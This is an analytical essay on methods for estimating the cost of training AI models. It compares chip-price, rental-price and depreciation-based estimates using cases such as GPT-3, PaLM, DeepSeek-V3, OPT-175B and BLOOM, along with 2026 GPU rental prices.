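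When memory gets more expensive, the price of a chip can rise by more than the added cost. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, which Epoch AI puts at $10 to $20 per gigabyte, or about $2,100 in total at the midpoint. If that cost doubled and NVIDIA passed on only the increase, a $26,000 chip would become 8% more expensive. If NVIDIA also kept its 75% margin on the increase, the price would rise by about $8,500, or about a third.

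The reported increases are for whole servers, which contain a lot of other memory, so they don't show how much the price of the GPU has changed. Fortune also reports that NVIDIA raised the prices of its gaming cards. Such a shortage therefore affects the average price trend as well as data-centre chips, and could slow the growth of price-performance for a time. The chip-price method uses release prices, which are usually too high for later buyers but could be too low for a Grace Blackwell system delivered in 2027.

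### Chips that a company designs itself

Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's prices for part of their computing by designing their own chips, but they still pay another company's profit margin. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and arranges their production, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps about 60% of what Google pays. The price is the production cost divided by one minus the margin, so at that margin a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make costs Google $1,000 / 0.4 = $2,500.

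By this method, the TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make and Google pays about $12,000, although other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. For the older TPU v4, the method gives $3,400, about a third less than the $5,000 that Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024. Amazon, which owns the company that designs its Trainium chips, pays its outside partners less. SemiAnalysis puts the Trainium2 at about $4,000.

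None of these figures includes what Google and Amazon spent developing the chips. Cottier pointed out that Google may pay less for an hour of TPU time than a customer would, but it first had to pay for several generations of hardware. NVIDIA's customers also help pay for development through the price of each GPU.

The effect of leaving out development costs depends on the number of chips. If a design cost $1 billion (an illustrative figure) and the company made 100,000 chips, development would add $10,000 to each. Google now buys far more. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over that many chips the same $1 billion would add $1,250 to each. Leaving out development costs therefore probably caused a larger error for the early TPUs than it does today.

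Whether to include the development cost is partly a question of principle. The table below shows three cost estimates for a run of 10 million chip-hours on Trainium2, with the price of each chip spread over two years. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had received 1.4 million of these chips, so an assumed development cost of $1 billion adds about $700 to each. The last row uses NVIDIA's price for the same peak speed, based on a Trainium2 having about 66% of the speed of an H100.

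| What the estimate includes | Value per chip | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid to manufacturing partners | $4,000 | $2.3 million |
| The same, plus a share of development | $4,700 | $2.7 million |
| Price of equal speed in H100s, 2025 | $17,200 | $9.8 million |

For a single training run on chips the developer designed itself, the price paid to the manufacturing partners is the best measure of what the developer spent, since the development money is gone whether or not the run takes place. This reasoning is weaker over a longer period, because a company that wants to keep training on its own chips has to keep designing new ones. Development costs therefore belong in the budget of the whole programme, and in any comparison between a company that designs chips and one that buys them.

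The market price matters instead for estimating what it would cost somebody else to train the same system. It also shows what the owner gives up by using the chips rather than selling them. That loss was largely hypothetical when Google kept most of its TPUs, but Google and Broadcom now sell them to other companies, so Google could have sold each chip it uses for its own training.

NVIDIA is in the same position with its own GPUs. It developed Megatron-Turing NLG, the most expensive of Cottier's 48 systems, with Microsoft. The chip-price method gives a hardware cost of $3.0 million, based on a price that NVIDIA didn't need to pay.

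## Do cloud rental prices give a better estimate?

Many developers never buy the chips they train on. They rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and lets out the machines. What the provider paid for a GPU doesn't matter much to such a developer, who pays the provider's hourly price instead. The rental method therefore uses that price:

training cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

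An estimate based on rental prices doesn't need a replacement time, because the provider has already decided how quickly to recover the cost of the hardware. It doesn't need a utilisation rate either if the developer has published the chip-hours. Otherwise the estimator has to calculate the chip-hours from the training compute and an assumed utilisation rate, and an error in that rate affects a rental estimate as much as any other.

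### What an hour of rent pays for

The rent covers a share of the chip, its server, the network, the building, electricity and upkeep, plus the provider's profit. It also has to cover the hours when nobody rents the chip. Cottier's chip-price formula includes only the chip and assumes that someone uses it around the clock.

Electricity is a small part of the total. GPT-3's training used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, which at the average American price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour cost about $167,000. That is about $0.05 per chip-hour over the run's 3.55 million chip-hours.

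The provider's margin matters more. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI treated on-demand prices, which customers pay to rent by the hour without a commitment, as an upper limit on the developer's training cost. Cottier used rental prices only in a rough correction for systems whose developers had rented their chips. With an assumed margin of 67%, a customer pays 1 / (1 − 0.67), or about three times the provider's cost. Cottier guessed this applied to one system in five, which raises the average cost by a factor of (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4. Like the 50% discount for large buyers, this average factor fits no individual system.

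### Two estimates for GPT-3

A well-known rental estimate for GPT-3 comes from Li's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for Lambda, a cloud provider that rents out GPUs. Li calculated that a single V100 would need 355 years to train the model. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost $4.6 million, about four times Cottier's $1.1 million.

Both estimates start from 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gap comes from only two numbers:

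| | Li | Cottier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed achieved by each V100, trillion FLOP/s | 28 | 39 | – |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | – |
| Chip-hours | 3.1 million | 2.2 million | 1.4 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $0.52 | 2.9 |
| Cost | $4.6 million | $1.1 million | about 4 |

Changing only the utilisation would raise Cottier's estimate to $1.6 million. Changing only the hourly price would raise it to $3.3 million.

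Li got 28 trillion FLOP/s by doubling the V100's ordinary 32-bit speed, reasoning that tensor cores speed up real training by much less than their rated factor of eight. In an interview for TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy*, Li called the calculation "extremely simplified". A single V100 could not have trained the model, because the parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers and the largest GPU at the time had 48 gigabytes of memory.

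Li's guess at the speed was nevertheless closer to the 24.6 trillion FLOP/s that OpenAI measured. At that speed, training would take 3.55 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million by the rental method and $1.8 million at Cottier's hourly charge. These estimates differ only in the price of a chip-hour. At $1.50 an hour, renting a V100 continuously for about eight months would cost as much as buying the chip for $9,030, though part of the rent pays for the server, the network and other expenses.

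It isn't clear what kind of price the $1.50 was. Cottier treated it as an on-demand price, but Li described it as the lowest price available for a three-year reservation. If Li's description is right, the figure already includes the discount for a long commitment, and subtracting another would be a mistake.

### PaLM and Google's discounts

For PaLM, the trend method gives $3.2 million. Heim, the researcher who wrote *Transformative AI and Compute*, made three rental estimates, all of them much higher:

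- $17 million, from the chip-hours of the run and Google's rental price for the TPU v3, an older chip than the TPU v4s that trained PaLM.
- $23.1 million, from the training compute and a cloud price.
- $9.2 million, from the price that Lambda charged for A100 GPUs, as if Google had trained PaLM on those instead.

The highest figure is 2.5 times the lowest, so the rental method leaves considerable room for choice even when one person applies it to one system.

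Google disclosed unusually full details of this run. The run used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 of them for another 336 hours, including downtime and repeated steps, for a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. The $17 million estimate therefore works out to about $2 per chip-hour, compared with $0.38 for the trend method's estimate of $3.2 million.

In August 2022, Google Cloud took 37% off the on-demand price of a TPU v4 for customers who committed to one year, and 55% off for those who committed to three. Cottier assumed that Google still made a profit at the lower price, which would mean its own cost was lower still. Taking 55% off the $23.1 million estimate leaves $10.4 million, more than three times the trend method's figure.

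Google trained PaLM in its own data centre in Oklahoma and paid no rent, so the rental estimates are closer to what training PaLM would have cost an outside customer.

### The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero

The gap is largest for AlphaGo Zero, which cost an estimated $35 million by the rental method and $1.5 million by the trend method. DeepMind had not disclosed how many machines generated the program's practice games, so the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) worked backwards from the number of games.

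In a first experiment, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At an estimated 211 moves a game, that is 414 million seconds of computing. Three days is 259,200 seconds, so DeepMind must have used about 1,595 machines. Each machine contained four TPUs, and Google charged $6.50 an hour for a TPU, so the experiment cost about $3 million at rental prices. The better-known version played 29 million games over 40 days with a network twice as deep. Assuming that each move took twice as long, this run needed 5.4 million TPU-hours and cost $35.4 million.

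The hourly price is the least reliable part of this estimate. In its announcement of the $6.50 rate, quoted in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, Google said that each rented "Cloud TPU" contained four chips. If the TPUs in DeepMind's machines were single chips, the post priced each one as four, and the estimate should be about $9 million. Google also didn't start renting out TPUs until February 2018, four months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could have paid this price for the original run.

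Wired reported in 2017 that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had put the cost of the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero at up to $35 million. Cottier took this to mean the purchase price of the TPUs, which DeepMind probably also used for other work. If so, the figure could not confirm a rental estimate, although Cottier concluded from it that $1.5 million was probably too low.

### Charging a run with the value its hardware loses

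The examples so far compare a rent that covers everything with a purchase price that covers only the chip. Cottier and colleagues (2024) made the comparison fairer by including the cost of the rest of the hardware and by using the loss of market value instead of a fixed two-year period.

They began with the acquisition cost per chip:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The first factor adds the cost of the rest of the server. It is the average of the ratios for three NVIDIA chips, the P100 (1.54), the V100 (1.69) and the A100 (1.66). Each ratio is the price of a complete eight-GPU server divided by the price of eight separate GPUs. The second factor adds the cost of the network between servers, which accounted for about 19% of the cost of a cluster, so the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 1.23. Together the two factors double the price of the chip.

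Next, they assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which new chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After t years, its value is

value = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × t)

Hardware is therefore worth 72% of its original price after one year and 52% after two. The training run is charged with the value that disappears while it is using the chips:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × 0.14 × ln 10 × chip-hours / 8,760

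Multiplying 0.14 orders of magnitude a year by ln 10 (about 2.30) gives a continuous rate of 0.322, so at any moment the hardware is losing value at 32.2% a year. Dividing this rate by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an hourly charge.

The formula is an approximation because it ignores the fall in value during the run. For a run lasting a year, the estimated loss is 32% of the starting value, while the true loss is 28%. Most runs are much shorter, so the error is negligible.

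A new chip that costs $10,000 has an acquisition cost of 10,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $20,170 with its share of the server and network. The hourly charge is 20,170 × 0.322 / 8,760 ≈ $0.74, compared with $0.57 under the two-year rule of 2023. The charge then falls as the hardware ages:

| Charge per chip-hour | New | One year old | Two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, chip only | $0.37 | $0.27 | $0.19 |
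| 2024 model, with server and network | $0.74 | $0.54 | $0.39 |
| Two-year rule, chip only | $0.57 | $0.57 | $0.57 |

For the chip alone, the 2024 model gives a lower hourly cost than the two-year rule, even when the hardware is new. Its total starts higher only because it includes the server and network, and it falls below the two-year rule's $0.57 an hour after about ten months. Over two years of continuous use, the totals are almost the same, about $9,600 under the 2024 model and $10,000 under the two-year rule. So the short replacement time in Cottier's earlier study roughly made up for leaving out the other hardware.

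Cottier and colleagues also added the cost of energy. They multiplied the server's maximum power by the share it draws on average, which they estimated at 75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs. They then added 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution and applied the industrial electricity price for the year.

PaLM illustrates the difference between what chips cost their owner and what a customer pays to rent them. With the $5,176 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for a TPU v4, the model gives a cost of about $0.38 per chip-hour for new hardware, or $3.2 million for the 8.4 million chip-hours. The trend method happens to give the same total, but it left out the servers and the network, so the match doesn't support either estimate. The $3.2 million figure does suggest that most of the $17 million rental estimate was not a cost to Google, although the TPU price could be wrong by a factor of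 four.

### Rental prices compared with the 2024 model

Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices and 52 purchase prices for 24 kinds of hardware, dated between 2015 and 2023. They used the rental method to estimate the cost of training 36 frontier models. For each model, they picked the provider that the developer had most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. They looked for the price closest to the date when the developer would have obtained the chips, which they assumed was two months before training began. If no price fitted, they used one for similar hardware or from another date.

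They used the provider's public price for a three-year commitment, because the custom quotes they had requested were well below the public on-demand rates. They judged that a large customer can negotiate a price close to the three-year rate even for a shorter contract. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on only a few quotes.

Even with these discounted prices, the rental estimates were about twice as high on average as those based on hardware and energy. On-demand prices would have made the rental estimates even higher, and more than four times as high as an owner's costs if Google's 55% discount was typical. Multiplying a company's chip-hours by the on-demand price on a cloud provider's website can therefore give an estimate several times too high, even if the chip-hours are correct.

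A factor of two is less decisive for a single model. Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range for their GPU-based estimates at 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so a rental estimate of twice the central figure is well within that range. For BLOOM and OPT-175B, two language models whose costs are partly known, the rental figure was also more than twice the owner's cost.

Estimated training costs grow at nearly the same rate with either method, 2.5-fold a year using rental prices and 2.4-fold using hardware prices. An earlier summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, gave 2.6-fold for rental prices, so revising the study changed the rate as much as switching from hardware to rental prices did.

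This agreement depends on rents and hardware prices moving together, as they did on average up to 2023. If the ratio of rent to an owner's cost doubled over three years, the rental method would show costs growing about 3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, a difference of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the hardware-based approach for frontier models when the data allow it, because the largest developers mostly own their chips or have private agreements with a provider. They still consider the rental method useful for checking estimates of growth in training costs and for models whose hardware has no known purchase price.

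### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

Developers sometimes use the rental method themselves. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) applies it to a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that attracted wide attention for its low training cost. The report lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for the main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for the final adjustments. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

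That figure is an estimate that multiplies DeepSeek's own count of chip-hours by a conventional rate of $2 per hour. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 H800s as "our cluster", which suggests that it paid no hourly rent. It also states that the total leaves out earlier research and smaller test runs.

A second calculation shows how much the cost estimate depends on that convention. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, only about 10% below DeepSeek's count. But its predicted cost was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, which implies a price of $1.16 per GPU-hour.

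The 2024 model of Cottier and colleagues provides a check on the assumed rent of $2 an hour. At $30,000 for an H800, the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes, new hardware would cost about $2.23 per chip-hour with server and network, or $6.2 million for the run. If the hardware was a year old, the run would cost $4.5 million. DeepSeek's assumed rent is therefore close to an owner's cost, rather than about double it as is usual. Since the hourly price is reasonable, a reader who thinks $5.576 million is too little for such a model would do better to examine what the figure leaves out. Buying the cluster would have cost about $61 million for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with the servers and network.

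### Rents in 2026

Rental prices have since become harder to summarise in one number. Several companies now publish price indices for rented GPUs, but they measure different things:

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | H100 | $2.69 | Cloud rent on the trading platform Ornn |
| 7 September | H100 | $3.28 | The same |
| 7 September | H200 | $4.56 | The same |
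| 7 September | B200 | $6.75 | The same |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |
| 28 November | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price |

The Ornn prices come from a Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The two October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November prices from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

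In October, the median advertised price was 29% above the price in actual transactions. It was based on 36 listings from 34 providers.

Timing can matter as much as the type of price. The H100's rent on Ornn rose by 22% from August to September. For a run of 2.788 million chip-hours, the number DeepSeek-V3's training used, that raises the estimate from $7.5 million to $9.1 million. The B200's rent also seems to have risen, by about 40% between September and late November, though those two prices come from different series and may not be comparable.

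The rise fits poorly with the 2024 depreciation model. NVIDIA released the H100 in September 2022, and under the model one bought at release should have lost more than 70% of its value four years later. Ornn pointed out that customers were paying more for the chip when an ordinary depreciation model would show its value falling. The Korean report attributes this to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies to return to older ones.

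Under the model, an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would cost its owner about $0.85 an hour in late 2026, including server and network. The transaction index is more than three times as high, at $2.74 an hour. If the chip's resale value has held up along with its rent, its owner has lost even less than $0.85 an hour. Charging a run for lost value would then make training on old chips look nearly free, although the owner could have rented them out at the index price. In a shortage, rent better measures what the owner gives up by using the chips, and the depreciation charge is of little use.

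The gap is even wider for new chips. IREN paid about $46,000 per B200 in August 2025, including some other equipment. Renting one out continuously at $9.52 an hour would bring in that amount in less than seven months, before electricity and other running costs.

### Contracts and clusters

Rental prices also depend on how long the customer commits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data that separate spot rentals, which involve no lasting commitment, from one- and two-year contracts.

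Anthropic, for example, says in its stock-market filing that short-term computing costs it significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year commitments. The filing lists $5 billion of short-term computing for the third quarter of 2026, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). The company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it also returned to an operating loss.

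The filing covers all of Anthropic's computing, including answering customers' requests, so it doesn't show the cost of any training run. But 58% of the quarter's $17 billion revenue is about $9.8 billion, and $5 billion would be about half of that. So a large developer can buy much of its computing at short-term prices. The three-year price that Cottier and colleagues chose would have been too low for the short-term part, even if it was sensible for the years up to 2023.

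Rental price trends also depend on the size of the cluster. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without high-speed networking, and rising sharply for large clusters with fast links. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) also quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Both men have an interest in the market, since Baker invested early in NVIDIA and Musk's companies are large users of GPUs.

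Their account is still plausible, because training a large model requires chips that can exchange results quickly, while many smaller jobs do not. If it is right, an index that mixes all kinds of rentals will understate the price of a cluster suitable for frontier training. The index could even fall while the price of such a cluster rises.

### Matching the price to the developer

If a developer owns its chips, the best estimate of its spending is the value that the chips, servers and network equipment lose during the run, plus the cost of energy. A rental price shows what someone renting the hardware would have paid for the same run.

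A developer that rents chips on a long-term contract pays the rate set when it signed. Today's price index can be far from that rate, since a developer that signed a three-year contract before the 2026 price rise may still be paying the old one. If the contract is secret, the public price for a commitment of the same length is the closest substitute. The estimate should also include idle time, because the developer pays for every hour of the contract. At Google's 2022 discounts, a one-year commitment cost the same as 7.6 months on demand, and a three-year commitment the same as 16 months. A developer that needed the chips only for one two-month run would have paid less on demand, despite the higher hourly price.

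Rental prices give the most accurate estimate when a university group or start-up rents a few GPUs on demand for a short project, because it pays close to the price listed on the provider's website. The price still depends on the date and the provider, and there may be no on-demand price for a large connected cluster.

Some developers fall into more than one group. Suppose a company gets 70% of its chip-hours from a long contract at $2 per chip-hour and buys the rest at short notice for $5. It pays $2.90 on average, but a particular training run could have cost anywhere from $2 to $5 per chip-hour, depending on which chips it used. An outsider who doesn't know which chips those were can do no better than the average.

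## How close do the estimates come to real bills?

Checking an estimate against a bill requires knowing how many chip-hours a training run used and how much the developer spent on it. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found both figures for two language models, Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, from the international research collaboration BigScience. The models are almost the same size, and both were trained on A100s in 2021 and 2022.

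### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B in Microsoft's Azure cloud and published the engineers' logbook. Cottier and colleagues took from it a training time of 793.5 hours and a cost of $2,500 an hour, for a total of $1.98 million. The run used 992 chips, so this comes to about 787,000 chip-hours at $2.52 each.

Other sources support the training time. According to a technical note titled *OPT 175B*, the run needed 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and each chip achieved 147 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, 992 chips would take 819 hours. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a later family of models, assumes 34 days, or 816 hours, based on the same logs.

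The hourly cost is less certain because it is an approximate figure from a log, not an invoice. The run also took much longer than 793.5 hours of calendar time. It lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang of the OPT team put it at 56. If Meta paid for the cluster the whole time, the bill was between $3.4 million and $3.8 million.

The 2024 study's rental estimate of $1.5 million is about 25% below $1.98 million, and its estimate from hardware and energy costs, $0.7 million, is 65% below. Cottier and colleagues suggested that either the cluster cost more per hour than expected from its number of GPUs, or the figure in the log was too high.

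The 2023 formula also gives costs that are too low. For 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the trend method gives about $560,000, and the chip-price method gives about $940,000 at a reported price of $15,000 per A100. The formula assumes 35% utilisation, but OPT-175B reached 47%, so the run needed fewer chip-hours than the formula implies. With the actual chip-hours, the chip-price estimate falls further, to about $670,000.

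### BLOOM

BigScience trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using 1.16 million A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the training would cost about $2 million on rented hardware and $0.8 million to $0.9 million on owned hardware.

The real cost is harder to establish because BigScience received a grant of computer time. It had applied for 5 million GPU-hours, and the grant description gave the value as €3 million. The grant covered the whole project, including smaller models and experiments, so Cottier and colleagues attributed 37% of the grant's value to the final run, matching that run's share of the project's energy use. That comes to €1.1 million, or about $1.2 million.

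Splitting the grant in proportion to chip-hours gives a lower figure. A statement from the French research agency CNRS, *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, also puts the computing at 5 million hours. The final run took 1.16 million hours, or 23% of that, so its cost would be about $750,000. That estimate is too low if much of the other work ran on slower, cheaper chips.

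The developers' own estimate is inconclusive. In *Training cost estimate*, Le Scao put the cost at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. Taking 37% of that gives $0.7 million to $1.9 million, which includes the owner's-cost estimate and almost reaches the rental estimate.

### What two cases can show

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
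| Reported cost | $1.98 million | about $1.2 million |
| Rental estimate (2024) | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Hardware and energy estimate (2024) | $0.7 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| Chip-hours | 0.79 million | 1.16 million |
| Reported cost per chip-hour | $2.52 | $1.03 |

The rental estimate is closer for OPT-175B, which Meta trained in a commercial cloud, while the estimate of the owner's cost is somewhat closer for BLOOM, which was trained on a publicly owned machine. This is consistent with the rental method suiting developers who rent hardware and the hardware method suiting those who own it, but two systems could easily fit that pattern by chance.

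The reported costs imply prices for an hour on an A100 that differ by a factor of 2.4, which is more than the gap between the trend method and the chip-price method. This may be partly because of how the grant was valued. At €3 million for 5 million hours, a GPU-hour on Jean Zay was worth €0.60, whereas the rental estimate for BLOOM assumes about $1.70. If the €0.60 reflects what the machine cost to run rather than what a customer would pay, it was likely to be close to the owner's-cost estimate.

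Both comparisons test only the price of a chip-hour, because the number of chip-hours was already public. For a system such as GPT-4, an outsider has to estimate that number too. The two cases also provide no evidence about TPUs, whose cost is especially uncertain, or about the growth of costs over time, since the runs took place within months of each other.

### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

More recent disclosures often give either the chip-hours or the cost. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French model Lucie 7B took 574,564 H100-hours on a newer part of Jean Zay, about 5% of the hours that part can supply in a year. Anyone who knew its purchase price and expected lifetime could use that share to calculate the owner's hardware cost without looking up the price of a chip.

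The Swiss project behind the Apertus models states its funding in GPU-hours. EPFL's *Apertus* describes an investment of over 10 million, which also covers research on other models. The latest version's paper, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), reports about 2 million GPU-hours in the main logged training runs, out of 9 million allocated over the whole project. Counting the full allocation toward those runs would overstate their cost more than fourfold, and BLOOM's grant poses the same problem.

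Other developers calculate the cost they report by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed price. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the cost of its language model at €500,000, based on 250,000 GPU-hours at an assumed €2 each. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour and notes that developers often report costs this way, as DeepSeek did. These figures are useful records of chip-hours, but checking a rental estimate against them would only compare one assumed price with another.

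Company filings report actual spending, but only for whole companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing from late 2024 to late 2025, all of it on cloud services. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models cost about $32 million, but their figure depends on an assumed rental price. The filing sets an upper limit, since the final runs can't have cost more than all research computing, but an estimate four times as high would also fall below that limit.

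Z.ai's $216 million is less useful even as a limit, because it covers fees to outside computing providers but not research hardware the company owns. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, with no breakdown by run. If a company that rents all its chips, such as MiniMax, published its total chip-hours alongside its spending, outsiders could at least calculate the average price it paid.

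### Cottier's list of biases

With so few bills available, Cottier tried another check in the 2023 study for Epoch AI. This was to list the ways in which the chip-price method could be wrong on average and guess the size of each:

| Source of error | Correction factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts for large buyers | 0.61 | A guessed 50% discount for 77% of systems |
| Falling prices after a chip's release | 0.75 | Midpoint of an observed 7% fall and the 43% implied by the trend |
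| Cloud providers' margins | 1.4 | A guessed 67% margin, paid for one system in five |
| Energy | 1.2 | One example, GPT-3 |
| Networking and other hardware | 1.2 | A guess influenced by the energy figure |

The top two factors lower the estimate and multiply to 0.46. The other three raise it and multiply to 2.0. All five multiply to 0.92, so Cottier concluded that the chip-price estimates were about right on average. This surprised Cottier, who stressed that the guesses had not been adjusted to cancel out.

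The agreement depends heavily on the values chosen for the factors. The calculation uses an error of 25% for falling prices, and its five factors multiply to 0.92. Cottier's heading for falling prices gives the error as 16%, which would raise the product to 1.03. Using only the observed 7% fall would raise it to 1.14. If the 25% is kept but large buyers got 20% off instead of 50%, the product would be about 1.3. The 20% discount is closer to the recent evidence on NVIDIA's prices.

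Cottier's factor of 1.2 for other hardware now looks much too low. Cottier reasoned that the rest of a cluster should cost far less than the GPUs because GPUs are so difficult to make. But the 2024 study found that chips, servers and networking together cost twice as much as the chips alone. Using 2.0 instead of 1.2 raises the product of all five factors to about 1.5.

Even that may be misleading, because the list contains no correction for the two-year replacement time. The 2024 depreciation model writes off only about half the hardware's value in two years. Including this slower write-off would lower the product to about 0.7. The chip-price method's estimates could therefore be too low or too high on average, depending on how quickly one assumes hardware loses value.

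### How much energy adds

The energy factor is the only one on the list that comes from measurements of a training run. The $167,000 for GPT-3's electricity, at $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, is based on the measured power of the system, including memory, fans, host processors and network interfaces, plus the data centre's overhead. That is 24% of the trend method's $700,000 estimate and 15% of the chip-price method's $1.1 million. Cottier averaged the two percentages and rounded to 20%. Since the factors on the list are corrections to the chip-price method, 15% would have been the consistent choice.

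Even 15% is probably too high, because the energy figure covers the whole run, while the $1.1 million hardware cost is based on too few chip-hours. With the actual chip-hours, the hardware cost is $1.8 million, and energy adds about 9%.

Electricity also appears to be a small share of the cost for the other two models. *BLOOM* (2022) gives 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM's final run and 324 for OPT-175B. At the same $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would have cost about $56,000 for BLOOM and $42,000 for OPT-175B, or 5% and 2% of their reported costs. France's electricity price was different, but even at three times the price, BLOOM's share would be about 14%.

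### Why Cottier doubled the estimates anyway

Cottier ultimately thought true costs were twice the chip-price estimates, even though the listed biases nearly cancelled out. Cottier thought the outside estimates based on rental prices for GPT-3, PaLM and AlphaGo Zero were too high, but gave them some weight.

The factor of two comes from PaLM. PaLM had no chip-price estimate, so Cottier doubled the trend method's $3.2 million to get a substitute of $6.4 million. The discounted rental estimate of $10.4 million is 1.6 times that, which Cottier rounded up to 2.

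This is a weak basis for correcting every system in the data. It relies on one model and a rental price, and the chip-price figure in the comparison is itself a guess. The two reported costs give mixed support:

| | Chip-price estimate | Doubled | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $0.94 million | $1.9 million | $1.98 million |
| BLOOM | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | about $1.2 million |

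The estimates for OPT-175B and BLOOM both use a price of $15,000 per A100. The BLOOM estimate starts from the published chip-hours, so it doesn't depend on a guess at utilisation. Doubling the estimates brings the one for OPT-175B very close to the logbook figure but makes the one for BLOOM much worse. This suggests that a single correction factor doesn't suit all developers, since OPT-175B was trained on a rented system and BLOOM on a publicly owned one.

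### The simulated error ranges

The list of biases concerns the average system. To find out how far an estimate for a single system could be off, Cottier ran a simulation. It drew 10,000 random combinations of errors in the four inputs to the cost formula, using these 90% ranges:

- chip price: half to twice the value used
- training compute: half to twice the value used
- replacement time: one to four years, against the assumed two
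- utilisation: 10% to 60%, against the assumed 35%

In 90% of the draws, the cost came out between 0.2 and 5 times the original estimate.

The range is narrower than the four inputs might suggest, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If all four inputs were at the costly end of their ranges, the true cost would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 3.5 = 28 times the estimate, but that is very unlikely if the errors are independent. For independent errors, a good approximation is

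combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

where each f is the factor by which one input could be wrong. Three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined factor of 3.3. Adding a factor of 3.5 for low utilisation raises it to 5.7, slightly above the simulated 5. Utilisation therefore does the most to widen the upper end of the range.

Cottier chose these input ranges by judgement and admitted that a preference for round numbers had probably influenced them. Doubling the central estimate also doubles both ends of the range, to 0.4 and 10 times the chip-price figure. For GPT-3, this gives a central estimate of $2.2 million and a range of $440,000 to $11 million.

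The 2024 study ran a similar simulation for its own model of hardware and energy costs. The 90% range was 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for systems trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The results were most sensitive to chip price, which was uncertain by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs, and to chip-hours, which were uncertain by a factor of three. For GPUs, the combined uncertainty from these two inputs is a factor of 3.7, so the other inputs add little.

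The hardware and energy estimate for OPT-175B was too low by a factor of 2.8, which is within that range. But much of the range allows for unknown chip-hours, which were public for OPT-175B. The estimate was more likely too low because it left out the cloud provider's profit, which the simulation doesn't cover.

### Comparing the errors with the gap between the methods

For a single system, the twofold gap between the methods is small compared with the simulated range of 0.2 to 5, a 25-fold spread. Switching methods will usually keep an estimate well inside that range.

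The ratio between the two methods' estimates is much better established than either dollar figure. Errors in training compute, utilisation and replacement time affect both methods equally, so only errors in price-performance can change the ratio.

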